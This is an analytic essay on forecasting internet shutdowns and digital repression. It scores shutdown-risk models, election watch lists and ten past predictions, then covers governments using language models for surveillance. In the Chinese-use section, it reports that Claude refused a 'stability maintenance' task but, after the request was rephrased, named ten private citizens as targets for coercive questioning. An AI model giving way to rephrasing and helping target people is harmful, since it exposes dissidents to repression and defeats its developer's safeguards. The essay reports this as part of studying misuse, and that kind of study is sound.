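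| Below 5% | Cuba, Comoros, Senegal, Pakistan, Iran, Mauritania, Algeria, Palestine, Russia (0.31%) | 5 of 9 |

The highest scores did pick out countries that went on to have shutdowns. The simple forecast could not, because it gives all 17 countries the same 55%. But a list of countries with shutdowns in 2024 would also have picked out many of the countries that had them in 2025. The Internet Society had recorded shutdowns in 16 countries in 2024 by the time it published the scores, and 12 of those had one in 2025. The table also gives little evidence of how well NetLoss ranks the rest of the world, because the Internet Society discussed mainly countries with recent shutdowns.

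The probabilities look far too low. Iran's risk was 3.54%, yet Access Now lists 11 shutdowns there in 2025. It counts 17 within Russia but considers that a severe undercount, because the government may have imposed hundreds or even thousands of disruptions. The Internet Society gives no time period for the risks. If they are monthly, Iran's comes to about 35% a year, which is reasonable, but Russia's comes to less than 4%. A simple forecast based only on whether a country had past shutdowns would have done much better for Russia. It would have given Panama only 7%, but the Internet Society put Panama's risk close to 0%, and the country had its first shutdown a year later.

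The Internet Society also suggested using its index of internet resilience, which scores how robust a country's networks are. It noted that 73% of the countries with a shutdown in 2024 scored below 40%. That figure would help a forecaster only if they also knew what share of countries without a shutdown scored below 40%, because many poor countries have weak networks that their governments leave on.

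The highest accuracy reported in this literature, over 93%, comes from a study that does not forecast shutdowns. In *Modeling Digital Repression*, Forner (2026) used data on 566 shutdowns from 1995 to 2011 and Polity data on regimes. One model estimates how severe a shutdown was, and another uses the event to classify the type of regime behind it. Forner says the models are not designed for real-time prediction.

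Models trained on these data could not easily be adapted to predict shutdowns, either, because every case is a shutdown. The data leave out the ordinary years in which a similar government left the internet on. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If, hypothetically, 85% of the events came from autocracies, always answering "autocracy" would be 85% accurate. The data also end in 2011, when far fewer people had smartphones.

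The Oxford Internet Institute's *Internet Shutdowns and Mobilisation* project also used predictive modelling from late 2023 to October 2024, but it mainly studied whether governments had already switched from older kinds of censorship to shutdowns.

### Which country, and which day

A model can be very good at ranking countries by shutdown risk without being able to predict when shutdowns will happen. Suppose that, over 100 days, one country has shutdowns on 20 days and nine others have none. A model that gives the first country a 20% risk every day and the others 0% has an AUC of 0.96 across all the country-days, because AUC compares days with shutdowns to days without them, and almost all the days without them are in the other nine countries. Within the first country, the model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

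The developer Voidly reports this kind of gap in its own model, *Shutdown Risk*, which estimates the chance of a shutdown in each of 53 countries over the next seven days. The model combines a country's general risk with measurements from volunteers' devices, which test whether websites and apps are reachable. Voidly trained it on 287 shutdowns in 44 countries that Access Now had verified. Voidly tested its own product, but some of the results it reports are unfavorable.

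When Voidly trained the model on earlier data and tested it on later data, the AUC across countries was about 0.87. For days within a country, the AUC was 0.74 when the model had been trained on data from the whole period, but between 0.36 and 0.38 on later data, where it tended to give days with a shutdown lower risks than days without one. Voidly attributes this to shutdowns clustering in time. If a country has a wave of shutdowns in one year, a model may learn to treat days resembling that year as high-risk, and then be wrong when the next wave comes under different conditions. Voidly advises against using its model to predict the day of a shutdown.

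The 0.87 is also less impressive than it looks, because Voidly compares its model with chance and does not report how well a list of past offenders would have done on the same test. Ranking countries by whether they had a continuing shutdown, a past one or none gave an AUC of 0.85 for 2025, but that test covered whole years and all countries, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

Voidly's live record is too short to show whether shutdowns can be predicted. In June 2026 its site showed 474 predictions, 25 of which gave a country an elevated risk, meaning a probability of at least 18%. None of the 25 had come true. If the probabilities were accurate and the predictions independent, the chance of 25 misses would have been under 1%. But only three countries (Myanmar, Russia and Pakistan) had elevated risk at the time, so the 25 were probably repeated warnings about a few places. Access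 Now also confirms many shutdowns only later, so some of the apparent misses may turn out to have been correct.

The forecast for India, by contrast, seems too low. Voidly gave India a 6.2% chance of a shutdown in the week after 13 June 2026. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, and if they had fallen at random through the year, about 70% of weeks would have had at least one. India's shutdowns do come in bunches, but 6.2% is still hard to reconcile with that rate. The forecast is probably low because most of the shutdowns are regional and affect mobile networks, so they barely show up in measurements for the country as a whole. Voidly acknowledges that regional shutdowns are harder for it.

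The timing of shutdowns is much easier to predict once a series has started. Bischof and colleagues found that the median interval between the starts of successive shutdowns in the same country was one day, compared with 39 days for spontaneous outages. About 68% of shutdowns began exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one, and 72% began between midnight and 6 a.m. local time. Much of this pattern comes from the nightly cuts that followed Myanmar's 2021 coup and from exam shutdowns in Syria. Someone in Myanmar in 2021 could forecast the next night's cut quite confidently from the last one, but the pattern can't predict the first night of a series, which is the one people most need to know about in advance.

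### Scoring the election watch lists

Each year Access Now lists countries where it fears a shutdown around an election. These lists are closer to real forecasts than most of the models, because they name particular countries and dates. Access Now chooses countries with a history of shutdowns whose political, economic or human rights situation suggests another could follow. It reports how the lists turned out itself, and its *2025 elections and internet shutdowns watch* gives the results for 2024.

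| List | Watched countries that voted | Shutdowns around the vote | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least 25 | 7: Azerbaijan, Comoros, India, Mauritania, Mozambique, Pakistan, Venezuela | 28% |
| 2025 | 12 | 3: Belarus, Cameroon, Tanzania | 25% |
| 2026, to September | 8 | 2: Uganda, Republic of the Congo | 25% |

The 2025 row leaves out Niger, whose election had no date. The 2026 row leaves out The Gambia and South Sudan, both due to vote in December, and Somaliland, whose election also had no date.

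About one in four watched countries had a shutdown, and the share hardly changed from year to year, so a forecaster could give each country on the next list a probability of about 27% (12 out of 45). That is well above the rate for elections in general. The Internet Society tracked seven election-related shutdowns in 2024, when 85 countries voted, according to its *Will Election-related Internet Shutdowns Continue in 2025?*, so at most about 8% of voting countries had one. But 27% is no higher than the rate in sub-Saharan Africa, where about a third of national elections had some kind of disruption between 2015 and 2020. For an African election, a forecaster could do about as well by knowing the region as by knowing that the country was on the list.

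The 2025 list also missed four of the eight countries where Rosson and Anthonio count election-related shutdowns that year (Guinea, Myanmar, Pakistan and Uganda). Access Now put Uganda on the 2026 list, in time for its general election that January. Myanmar and Pakistan had long records of shutdowns, so a rule that flagged every country with past shutdowns and an upcoming vote would have caught them but produced more false alarms.

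The number of hits depends on the source. The watch list shows no shutdown around Venezuela's legislative election in May 2025, but Rosson and Anthonio count platform blocks that began in August 2024 and were still in force. The watch list gives no result for Guinea-Bissau, but Rosson and Anthonio record a shutdown that they attribute to protests or political instability. If both countries count as hits, the 2025 share of hits rises from 25% to 42%.

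The kind of election may matter. On the 2025 and 2026 lists, five of the 13 countries holding what Access Now calls a general or presidential election had a shutdown, compared with none of the seven holding legislative or local votes. Rulers probably worry more about a vote that could remove them. But this pattern comes from looking at the results afterwards and rests on 20 elections, and Venezuela would be an exception if its blocks counted as a shutdown. It should be tested on later lists before anyone relies on it.

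The lists are also hard to score because Access Now publishes them to prevent shutdowns. Before elections, it lobbies governments to promise to keep the internet on. Zambia's government blocked social media during the 2021 election, and the country's High Court ruled against the block. In 2026 Zambia was on the watch list, and the internet stayed on. The warning could have been mistaken, or the ruling and the lobbying could have prevented a shutdown. Uganda's government received similar appeals, including from United Nations experts, and cut the internet for five days anyway.

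## How well did past forecasts of digital repression hold up?

Past forecasts of digital repression usually got the direction of change right, but they were less reliable about how far governments would go and often wrong about the methods they would use. These findings are based on ten predictions from eight texts published between 2000 and 2019, ranging from early hopes that the internet would weaken autocrats to later warnings that AI would strengthen them. Most of the texts gave no date and no test for their predictions, so anyone checking them has to decide what would count as a correct prediction.

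### Early hopes for the internet

In March 2000, US President Bill Clinton wanted Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000), he predicted that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem" and compared China's attempts to control the internet to trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

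He expected this because the Communist Party had controlled people partly by being their employer, landlord and shopkeeper. As people left state firms and went online, the party would have fewer ways to control them, and they would demand a greater say in how they were governed.

People did leave state firms and go online, but the party found new instruments of control, including the private companies that Clinton expected to loosen its grip. According to Diamond's *Liberation Technology* (2010), Chinese search and social media companies agreed to censor themselves more tightly than foreign ones did. The Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet, blocked many foreign alternatives. Freedom House rated China the worst abuser of internet freedom in 2018 and placed it at the bottom again in 2025, alongside Myanmar.

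Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford University, was more careful than Clinton. He described technology as "merely a tool" that dictators could use as well as democrats, and he expected politics to decide who won. He noted that a desperate government could always shut down the internet. He also made some claims about particular countries that can be checked.

Diamond thought **Malaysia** was possibly closer to a democratic breakthrough than at any time in the previous four decades. The ruling coalition controlled print and broadcasting, but an online newspaper, Malaysiakini, had become the country's most visited news site. In May 2018 the coalition lost a national election for the first time since independence, despite a new law against "fake news" that the government had used in the campaign. The coalition was back in government by 2020 as part of a new alliance, but Diamond's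 main claim held up. He had said that a transition would be due mainly to politics rather than to the internet.

He was less cautious about **Iran**. After the government crushed the protests that followed the 2009 election, he wrote that the internet was building the awareness and organisation that "will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran". The same system was still in power in 2025, when Access Now counted 11 internet shutdowns there. Because he set no deadline, the prediction cannot be proved wrong.

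How accurate Diamond's article looks also depends on the year. It looked prescient in early 2011, when protesters who had organised partly online toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. It looked less so by 2018, when Egypt had blocked some 500 websites and had one of that year's two largest declines in Freedom House's internet ratings.

Diamond argued that people in China communicated too much online for the government to monitor and censor it all. He put the number of internet police at 50,000 for more than 380 million users, or about one for every 7,600. The police could not read everything, as he said, but they didn't need to, because they usually removed "harmful content" within a day or two and arrests taught other people to be careful. AI has since weakened his argument further, because the argument depended on the cost of human labour.

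### The citizen score that never came

Many Western writers expected China to give every citizen a single score for trustworthiness by about 2020. It never did.

The idea came from a plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in June 2014, the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). The plan covered government, business, social behaviour and the courts. It promised that by 2020 China would have laws on social credit, credit records covering the whole of society, and a system of rewards and punishments, according to Xinhua's *China outlines its first social credit system* (2014).

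Western accounts recast China's plan as a rating of individual citizens. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), drawing on an article in Wired UK, reported that China planned to launch a system in 2020 to rate its citizens' trustworthiness. Nicholas Wright, a British neurologist who studies AI and politics, wrote in Foreign Affairs in July 2018 that the scheme would compute "an integrated grade" for every citizen's conduct. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, a Freedom House report (Shahbaz 2018), described a system that rated citizens by combining data on their online and offline behavior, with a "full rollout" due in 2020.

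The expectation drew on three separate things:

- **A private score.** In 2015 Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit, a voluntary service with scores from 350 to 950. People could raise their score by giving to charity or befriending high scorers, and a high score could get them out of paying a hotel deposit.
- **Local experiments.** Some cities tried points or penalties of their own, for conduct such as eating on the subway. Few of these schemes spread or became part of a larger system, according to The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*.
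- **Government blacklists.** A state website listed people who had "lost" their social credit and showed how many millions could not buy air or rail tickets.

Shahbaz noticed that reporters were conflating the private and state systems, but he still expected the state to rate everyone.

Some experts correctly doubted at the time that China would introduce a single social credit score by its 2020 deadline. In November 2018, the legal scholar Jamie Horsley published an article in Foreign Policy under a headline denying that the score was real. Polyakova and Meserole (2019) cited her in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution. They wrote that the deadline "will likely prove infeasible" and called the single score "more an aspiration than a reality". They were right about the outcome but may have been wrong that China aspired to a single score. An all-encompassing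 score was never part of the original plan, according to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, an analysis by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Officials were building files on whether people and companies obeyed the law, and they ended the points-based pilots or made them voluntary.

China still had no nationwide social credit score for individuals in 2026, according to the consultancy MS Advisory, and policy has moved further towards companies. A March 2025 guideline set out 23 measures aimed at a unified national market, according to CGTN's *China unveils new guideline to boost social credit system* (2025). In April 2026 the government announced a framework for evaluating businesses' credit, partly to help small firms borrow, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026).

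The Chinese government also missed its own targets for the social credit system. The system's rewards and punishments exist, but in 2021 poor data sharing between agencies was still holding back its records. The government published a draft of a national social credit law in November 2022 but had not enacted it by mid-January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. An official plan with a deadline is better evidence of what a government wants than of what it will have by that date.

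The lack of a score is weak evidence of how much control the Chinese government has, because a travel ban needs only a list of names. The forecasts of a score were right that the government would use its records to punish people, including some of its critics. Activists told Freedom House that they had lost their freedom to travel after criticising official policy. But the forecasts were wrong about the method and about how many people it would affect.

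### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

The most careful warning came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It argued that many authoritarian governments could gather data on most of their citizens but could not afford to use it efficiently. AI would help them choose whom to watch, for example by mapping social networks to find the leaders of a subversive group. It would also reduce the cost of watching each person, for example by picking out the video clips an officer should see.

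This forecast held up fairly well in China within the five years. *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* (Peterson and Hoffman, 2022) reports that Chinese police concentrate their surveillance on lists of "key personnel", which include people who petition the government. By 2019, police in at least 12 projects appeared to have asked for software that could pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The savings have been smaller elsewhere, as Uganda's 522 camera operators suggest. Brundage and colleagues did not say how large the savings would be or how many governments would benefit, and they called the long-term effects unclear.

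#### The spread of China's model

Shahbaz warned that other governments would follow China, as did Polyakova and Meserole. Shahbaz wrote in November 2018 that a group of countries was already doing so by adopting extensive censorship and automated surveillance. Polyakova and Meserole expected demand for China's model to grow as governments in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America built new networks over the next decade.

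Past forecasts got the direction right. Freedom House's 2018 report recorded the eighth consecutive annual decline in internet freedom, and its latest edition, which covers the period to May 2026, recorded the 16th. But a forecaster who knew nothing about China and expected the trend to continue would have done just as well. Feldstein also forecast in 2019 that sub-Saharan Africa's low share of adopters would probably rise, and recent reports of fast growth there support him.

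None of these forecasters predicted how far the Chinese model would spread, and their estimates of how far it had already spread were probably too low. Shahbaz found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 countries. Polyakova and Meserole used the same number a year later, shortly before Feldstein's broader search found it in far more countries.

Many of the countries they named were already repressive. Wright's list of buyers and imitators included Ethiopia, Iran and Russia, all of which had internet shutdowns in 2025. It took little foresight to expect trouble there. Countries that could have gone either way are a better test, and the results are mixed:

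- **Zambia** was on Wright's list. Its government blocked social media during the 2021 election but left the internet on in 2026.
- **Malaysia** was on the list because its police had bought body cameras with Chinese face recognition. Voters had removed its government two months before the article appeared.
- **Angola** was one of Polyakova and Meserole's examples, because it had signed an agreement with Chinese companies for AI. In 2025 it had its first recorded shutdown.
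- **Ethiopia** gave Shahbaz some hope, because a new prime minister had loosened internet restrictions in 2018. From November 2020 the same prime minister's government cut off most communications in the northern region of Tigray for about two years.

According to these warnings, China would spread its model by selling equipment, lending money and training officials. Shahbaz reported that officials from 36 of the 65 countries had attended Chinese training sessions or seminars. Vietnamese officials attended one in April 2017, and the next year Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. Uganda and Tanzania also adopted restrictive laws after Chinese companies and officials became more active in Africa.

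The link between attending such events and passing a restrictive law is suggestive, but more than half of the countries had sent people, so many of those that passed a law would have attended by chance alone. A better test would compare how often attending and non-attending countries later passed similar laws. Uganda's government had also blocked social media during the 2016 election, before the law that Shahbaz cites.

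Two cities that received Huawei cameras show how much the cameras' use depends on who controls them. In 2017 the company gave 240 cameras with face recognition to Valenciennes in France. French law does not allow police to recognise faces in real time, so the city doesn't use all of the cameras' features, according to Peterson and Hoffman. Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, has 335 Huawei cameras that alert the authorities to people on a wanted list, although Huawei says it did not develop the recognition software. The army gained control of these cameras when it seized power in 2021, and it then removed the legal protections against surveillance and searches without a warrant.

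Local politics drives the demand for these systems and their use more than Chinese strategy does, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a US security publication. Unver and Ertan's finding that imports of Chinese AI were not associated with democratic backsliding is consistent with this. However, The Hill's *Don't let China and Russia export digital censorship* (2023) attributes a rise in digital censorship largely to those two countries, citing examples such as Nicaragua's copy of a Russian law on "foreign agents".

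Feldstein changed his emphasis as he collected data. His essay *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) presented China as driving the spread of AI to authoritarian and illiberal governments. Eight months later, his index recorded AI surveillance in a larger share of liberal democracies than of any other regime type. In a 2021 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that the world was fragmenting rather than dividing into democratic and autocratic camps, and that many democracies had adopted restrictive internet rules.

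#### Would democracies resist?

Wright predicted that liberal democracies were "unlikely to be won over" to digital authoritarianism. His main reason was path dependence, meaning that countries with strong traditions of liberty would use new technology differently from those without them. His example was Total Information Awareness, a US programme of the early 2000s that would have combined medical, financial and other records. Congress cut its funding after protests from the press and civil liberties groups, although parts of it continued out of public view.

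Wright's prediction has mostly held. Countries that were free in 2005 have largely stayed free, and no established democracy has clearly built a national system for controlling its opposition with AI. But the prediction was hard to disprove, since smaller abuses would not count against it. Police in Baltimore, for example, had already used face recognition to monitor and arrest protesters by the time Feldstein published his first index. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues more broadly that AI can support authoritarian practices under any type of government, by making surveillance cheaper and accountability harder to trace.

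Wright also thought competition with digital authoritarian states might push democracies to limit surveillance at home. The European Union's limits on live face recognition fit this idea, but Britain's growing use of the technology does not.

#### Russia

Polyakova and Meserole were too sceptical about Russia, although they had good reasons at the time. In April 2018 Russia's internet regulator tried to block the messaging app Telegram for refusing to give the security service access to encrypted messages. Telegram routed its traffic through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and the regulator responded by blocking at least 18 million internet addresses. This disrupted banks, transport and news sites, while Telegram kept working.

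In May 2019 President Vladimir Putin signed a "sovereign internet" law. It required internet providers to install equipment that blocks banned sites automatically and let the regulator take control of traffic in a crisis. Polyakova and Meserole expected this to be "costly if not impossible" because Russia's networks had so many connections to the rest of the world.

The regulator used the new equipment to slow Twitter across Russia in March 2021. A year later, after the invasion of Ukraine, it blocked Twitter and Facebook, which Polyakova and Meserole had named as sites Russians could still use. By 2025 local shutdowns had become common. Russia has not shown that it can cut the whole country off from the global internet for long while keeping the domestic one running, so Polyakova and Meserole may still be right about that, but the government gained much more control than they had expected.

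A broader forecast about Russia held up better. It was that Russia's mix of restrictive laws, pressure on companies and fairly simple technology might spread more easily than China's expensive system, because more governments have budgets and technical skills like Russia's. Nicaragua's law fits that forecast, and so does the popularity of internet shutdowns, which need little technology.

### The ten predictions together

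| Prediction | Source and date | What would have counted as true | Outcome by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China will fail to control the internet, and liberty will spread | Clinton, March 2000 | Chinese people can read, post and organise freely online | China is still at the bottom for internet freedom | Wrong |
| Malaysia may be near a democratic breakthrough | Diamond, July 2010 | The ruling coalition loses power in an election | It lost in 2018, then returned in an alliance | Right |
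| The internet will help bring down Iran's autocracy "eventually" | Diamond, July 2010 | The system falls | Still in power in 2025 | Open |
| China will have social credit laws, records on everyone, and rewards and punishments by 2020 | State Council, June 2014 | All three in force by the end of 2020 | Punishments in force, records incomplete, no national law | Partly right |
| China will give every citizen a single score | Nonprofit Quarterly, October 2017; Wright, July 2018 | A nationwide score | No such score | Wrong |
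| AI will make detailed surveillance cheaper for authoritarian governments | Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Such governments use it this way by early 2023 | Clear in China, less so in poorer countries | Right on direction |
| Liberal democracies will not turn to digital authoritarianism | Wright, July 2018 | None uses AI broadly to control its opposition | No clear case, but some abuses | Mostly right |
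| More governments will follow China's model | Shahbaz, November 2018; Polyakova and Meserole, August 2019 | More purchases and less internet freedom | Internet freedom fell every year and purchases probably rose, but China's influence is doubtful | Right on direction |
| China will not have a national citizen score by 2020 | Polyakova and Meserole, August 2019 | No score by the end of 2020 | No such score | Right |
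| Russia's "sovereign internet" will be costly if not impossible | Polyakova and Meserole, August 2019 | Russia cannot filter or cut its internet at will | Major sites blocked and frequent shutdowns, but no lasting isolation | Mostly wrong |

Only Clinton got the direction of change plainly wrong. Three predictions got the direction right but the size wrong. The Chinese government and the writers who expected a citizen score overestimated what China would build, and Polyakova and Meserole underestimated Russia. Most of the others did not say how large the change would be, so they could not be wrong about its size, and the predictions that held up best were often the least specific.

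The failed predictions erred in both directions. Clinton's prediction and the one about Russia underestimated government control, and the two about social credit overestimated it. If the Iran prediction also counts as failed, underestimates have a slight majority, but one reclassified case is weak evidence of a general tendency. The two social credit errors are not independent, because both predictions concern the same system.

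Forecasters may overestimate systems that depend on many agencies and underestimate those that a single agency can run. The citizen score would have required banks, hospitals, courts, police and local governments to share their data, and Feldstein found in his interviews that agencies are often bad at this. By contrast, one regulator controls Russia's filtering equipment, and a shutdown takes one order. But this pattern comes from the same few cases that it explains, so it would need to be tested on other predictions.

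Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, shows that a determined government can combine its data. After Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in August 2016, police expanded a network of checkpoints with iris scanners and access to nearby cameras. They collected Uyghurs' DNA, made some of them install spyware on their phones, and required every vehicle to carry a satellite navigation system. Polyakova and Meserole report that the authorities held up to a million people in camps and prisons.

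Xinjiang is also the most severe case of AI-enabled population control so far, and none of the ten predictions was a forecast of it. Clinton and Diamond did not foresee anything like it. It was already under way when the writers of 2018 and 2019 described it and used it to predict what might happen elsewhere. Wright thought that Beijing could extend the system to all of China if it wanted to, but nothing on that scale has appeared in the rest of the country. Checking a list of predictions can show how often warnings were false, but it misses events that nobody predicted.

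### How far to trust the verdicts

The ten predictions come mostly from well-known texts in English or English translation, and people tend to remember predictions that turned out strikingly right or wrong. Freedom House, for example, was still quoting Clinton's Jell-O line in 2018. Few people remember that a week before that speech, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he admitted that he did not know how China would look two decades later. In the Jell-O speech itself, he said that joining the World Trade Organization did not guarantee political reform in China. A fairer sample would include every prediction from a fixed set of publications in a given year, chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes.

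Many of these texts were also meant to persuade. Clinton was seeking votes for a trade bill, and the later warnings urged democracies to restrict exports and spend more on defending internet freedom. Advocates have a reason to describe the future as more hopeful or more alarming than they expect, so a wrong prediction does not always show poor judgement.

None of the texts gave a probability, so their scores depend on how readers interpret the wording. Polyakova and Meserole wrote that the 2020 deadline would "likely" prove infeasible. They might have meant 60%, for a Brier penalty of 0.16, or 95%, for a penalty of 0.0025. Wright wrote that the social credit scheme "will" compute a grade for every citizen. If that means 95%, his penalty is 0.90, while someone who had no idea and said 50% would have scored 0.25. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open avoid this problem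 by asking for a probability on a question with a closing date and written rules for deciding the answer.

Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. Shahbaz wrote that digital authoritarianism would become "an inescapable reality" if democracies failed to promote their own principles with equal determination. Democracies have done some of what he wanted, so it is hard to say whether that condition was met. In August 2018 the United States barred government agencies from using certain Huawei and ZTE products, and it later added sanctions and export controls. Peterson and Hoffman could not tell how well these measures were working because the surveillance industry's supply chains are so opaque. If the measures did slow the spread of Chinese systems, the warnings would look less accurate because people acted on them.

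Foreign criticism explains some missed forecasts better than others. It probably didn't stop the predicted citizen score, because the Chinese government had not planned one. It did affect some companies. In 2018 about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter demanding more openness about a plan for a censored search engine in China, and Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project. But Chinese internet users went on using censored search engines from Chinese companies.

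## Which governments are likely to adopt AI-enabled control next?

Most governments that use AI against their opponents over the next two years will probably be those that already do so or already own the tools. Cameras take money and years to install, so few first-time buyers will have them installed by the end of 2028. Language models, which can read, summarise, translate and write text, could speed up adoption, because a government can run them without a large purchase or many staff.

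The forecasts below cover purchase, deployment and use against opponents through the end of 2028. No published source gives these probabilities, which are original estimates as of December 2026. Several rest more on judgement than on data.

### How fast the list of adopters grows

Feldstein listed 75 of 176 countries as adopters in September 2019 and 97 of 179 in March 2022, so the share without documented AI surveillance fell from 57.4% to 45.8% in two and a half years. That is equivalent to 8.6% of the remaining countries adopting each year (57.4% × 0.914^2.5 = 45.8%). Counting the interval as three years gives 7.2%, so 8% a year is a fair summary.

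Some of the growth came from better searching. If eight of the 22 additions were the countries that Feldstein had left off the first list for lack of proof, only 14 were new adopters, and the yearly rate falls to 5.5%.

The counts for single tools point the same way, and the social media category that Feldstein added in 2022 does not affect them.

| Tool | Countries in 2019 | Countries in 2022 | Yearly rate among the rest |
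|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 | 4.7% |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 | 5.3% |
| Safe city | 56 | 64 | 2.4% |

About 5% is a reasonable rate for real new purchases. The 8% rate is better for forecasting the length of the next list, because the next search will also turn up old systems. If those rates hold from 2022 through the end of 2028, there will be between 121 and 132 adopters by then.

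Being on the list will then be of little use to a forecaster, because most countries will be on it. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, objected to the first index on similar grounds in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*. It argued that the index was wrong about how much more China uses AI surveillance than Western democracies do.

### One invented country, step by step

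Suppose an electoral autocracy has no documented AI surveillance, had large protests this year and will hold an election in 2028.

| Step | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of Carnegie's index | Starting rate | 8% a year |
| Better searching | Cut to the rate for real purchases | 5% a year |
| Hybrid regime | × 1.2 | 6% a year |
| Recent unrest | × 1.2 | 7.2% a year |
| Election due | None | 7.2% a year |
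| **Buys by the end of 2028** | Two years at 7.2% | **14%** |
| **Has a working system** | × 0.5 | **7%** |
| **Uses it against opponents** | × 0.4 | **3%** |

The multiplier for hybrid regimes comes from Feldstein's swing states. In 2022, 66% of them were adopters, compared with 54% of all countries, which implies a yearly rate about 1.4 times the average. The list of swing states rests partly on his judgement, so the table uses only half of the excess over the average. In the trade data, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest made a Chinese deal about 1.45 times as likely. That estimate is also uncertain, so the table again uses only half of the excess.

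The table does not adjust for wealth or military spending. Most of the remaining non-adopters spend little on their armies, so the starting rate already reflects low military spending. An approaching election has no known effect on purchases.

The 50% for deployment is a judgement. Some projects fail outright. Feldstein reports that a smart city in Kenya had barely started after thirteen years, and that pressure from legislators and activists in the Philippines delayed funding for a Huawei system. A network ordered in 2028 would also have little time to start working. The 40% for use is also a judgement, and it is high because Uganda's police used their cameras after protests within about a year of the purchase, and because governments like this one already punish critics by other means.

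If the same country already had a working network, its chance of using that network against opponents would be 40%, about 14 times higher. A forecaster with limited time should therefore first find out what the country's police already own.

### What language models change

Mali shows how a poor state can skip most of those steps. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the US company Anthropic, describes a customer who used its language model, Claude, to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The customer was probably an independent consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and calls, recognises a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. A language model writes a dossier on any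 phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

Claude wrote the software but did not analyse the intercepted data. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform still works because it runs on local computers with other AI models. Mali is not among the 50 largest military spenders, and sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest adoption rate in Feldstein's first index, so a forecasting model fitted to camera sales would have ranked Mali low. Anthropic's findings do not establish that the intelligence service has used the dossiers against opponents. However, the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detain and abduct opposition figures and journalists.

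Iran's security agencies had more staff and used Claude for analysis as well as engineering. Two linked units held 16 accounts. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, and it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts from 155,216 tweets. The other built a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-time tool and collected the identities of social media users. Both units fed data into a shared case system, where a person's file lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts next to a tab marked "action".

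Evidence from China ranges from individual experiments with AI to routine office use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI judged this to be adoption by individuals rather than institutions, and it could not tell whether anyone had built the tool. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes similar requests for help designing social media monitoring.

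By September 2026, Anthropic had described a local state security bureau that wrote a manual for other staff based on its own daily use of Claude. A city's cyber police had also connected Claude to a government surveillance database. In a third case, Claude refused to process a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning. The two companies see different customers, so the change between 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect which company's customers were observed.

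Chinese sources confirm that official use is spreading. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Hangzhou had added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. Many local police bureaus announced similar additions in 2025. A provincial prison authority said it was using DeepSeek to profile inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments. But Ryan and colleagues considered these city systems to be at an early stage in using generative AI.

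#### Fewer analysts, or the same number doing more?

If language models replace analysts, a lack of trained staff will no longer protect people in weak states. Anthropic reports that one Chinese office collecting intelligence on religious groups now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once required many teams of analysts. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that single employees or contractors are automating work that used to take a team. None of these surveillance cases involved the company's most powerful models.

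But other Chinese operations still employ many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user wrote of 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The operators already used locally run models for monitoring and profiling, but they also ran fake accounts, filed false complaints and put up posters near critics' relatives, which a text-reading model does not do for them. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still want people for cultural and political judgement.

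These accounts fit together if models greatly reduce the work of reading but only slightly reduce the work of acting on the results. If a platform like Mali's wrongly flagged one SIM card in a thousand, officers would have 25,000 false leads to check or ignore. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues more generally that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. A weak state may therefore be able to find a few dozen known critics long before it can watch everyone, and its ruler may want only a few dozen arrests.

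Language is another limit. According to Ryan and colleagues, most commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other small languages too poorly for monitoring, so the Chinese state is paying for special ones and wants to use them along the Belt and Road as well. China's law on ethnic unity, which took effect in mid-2026, reaches into classrooms and homes. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that it creates new demand for AI because only AI can supply enough labour to enforce it.

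#### How the forecast changes

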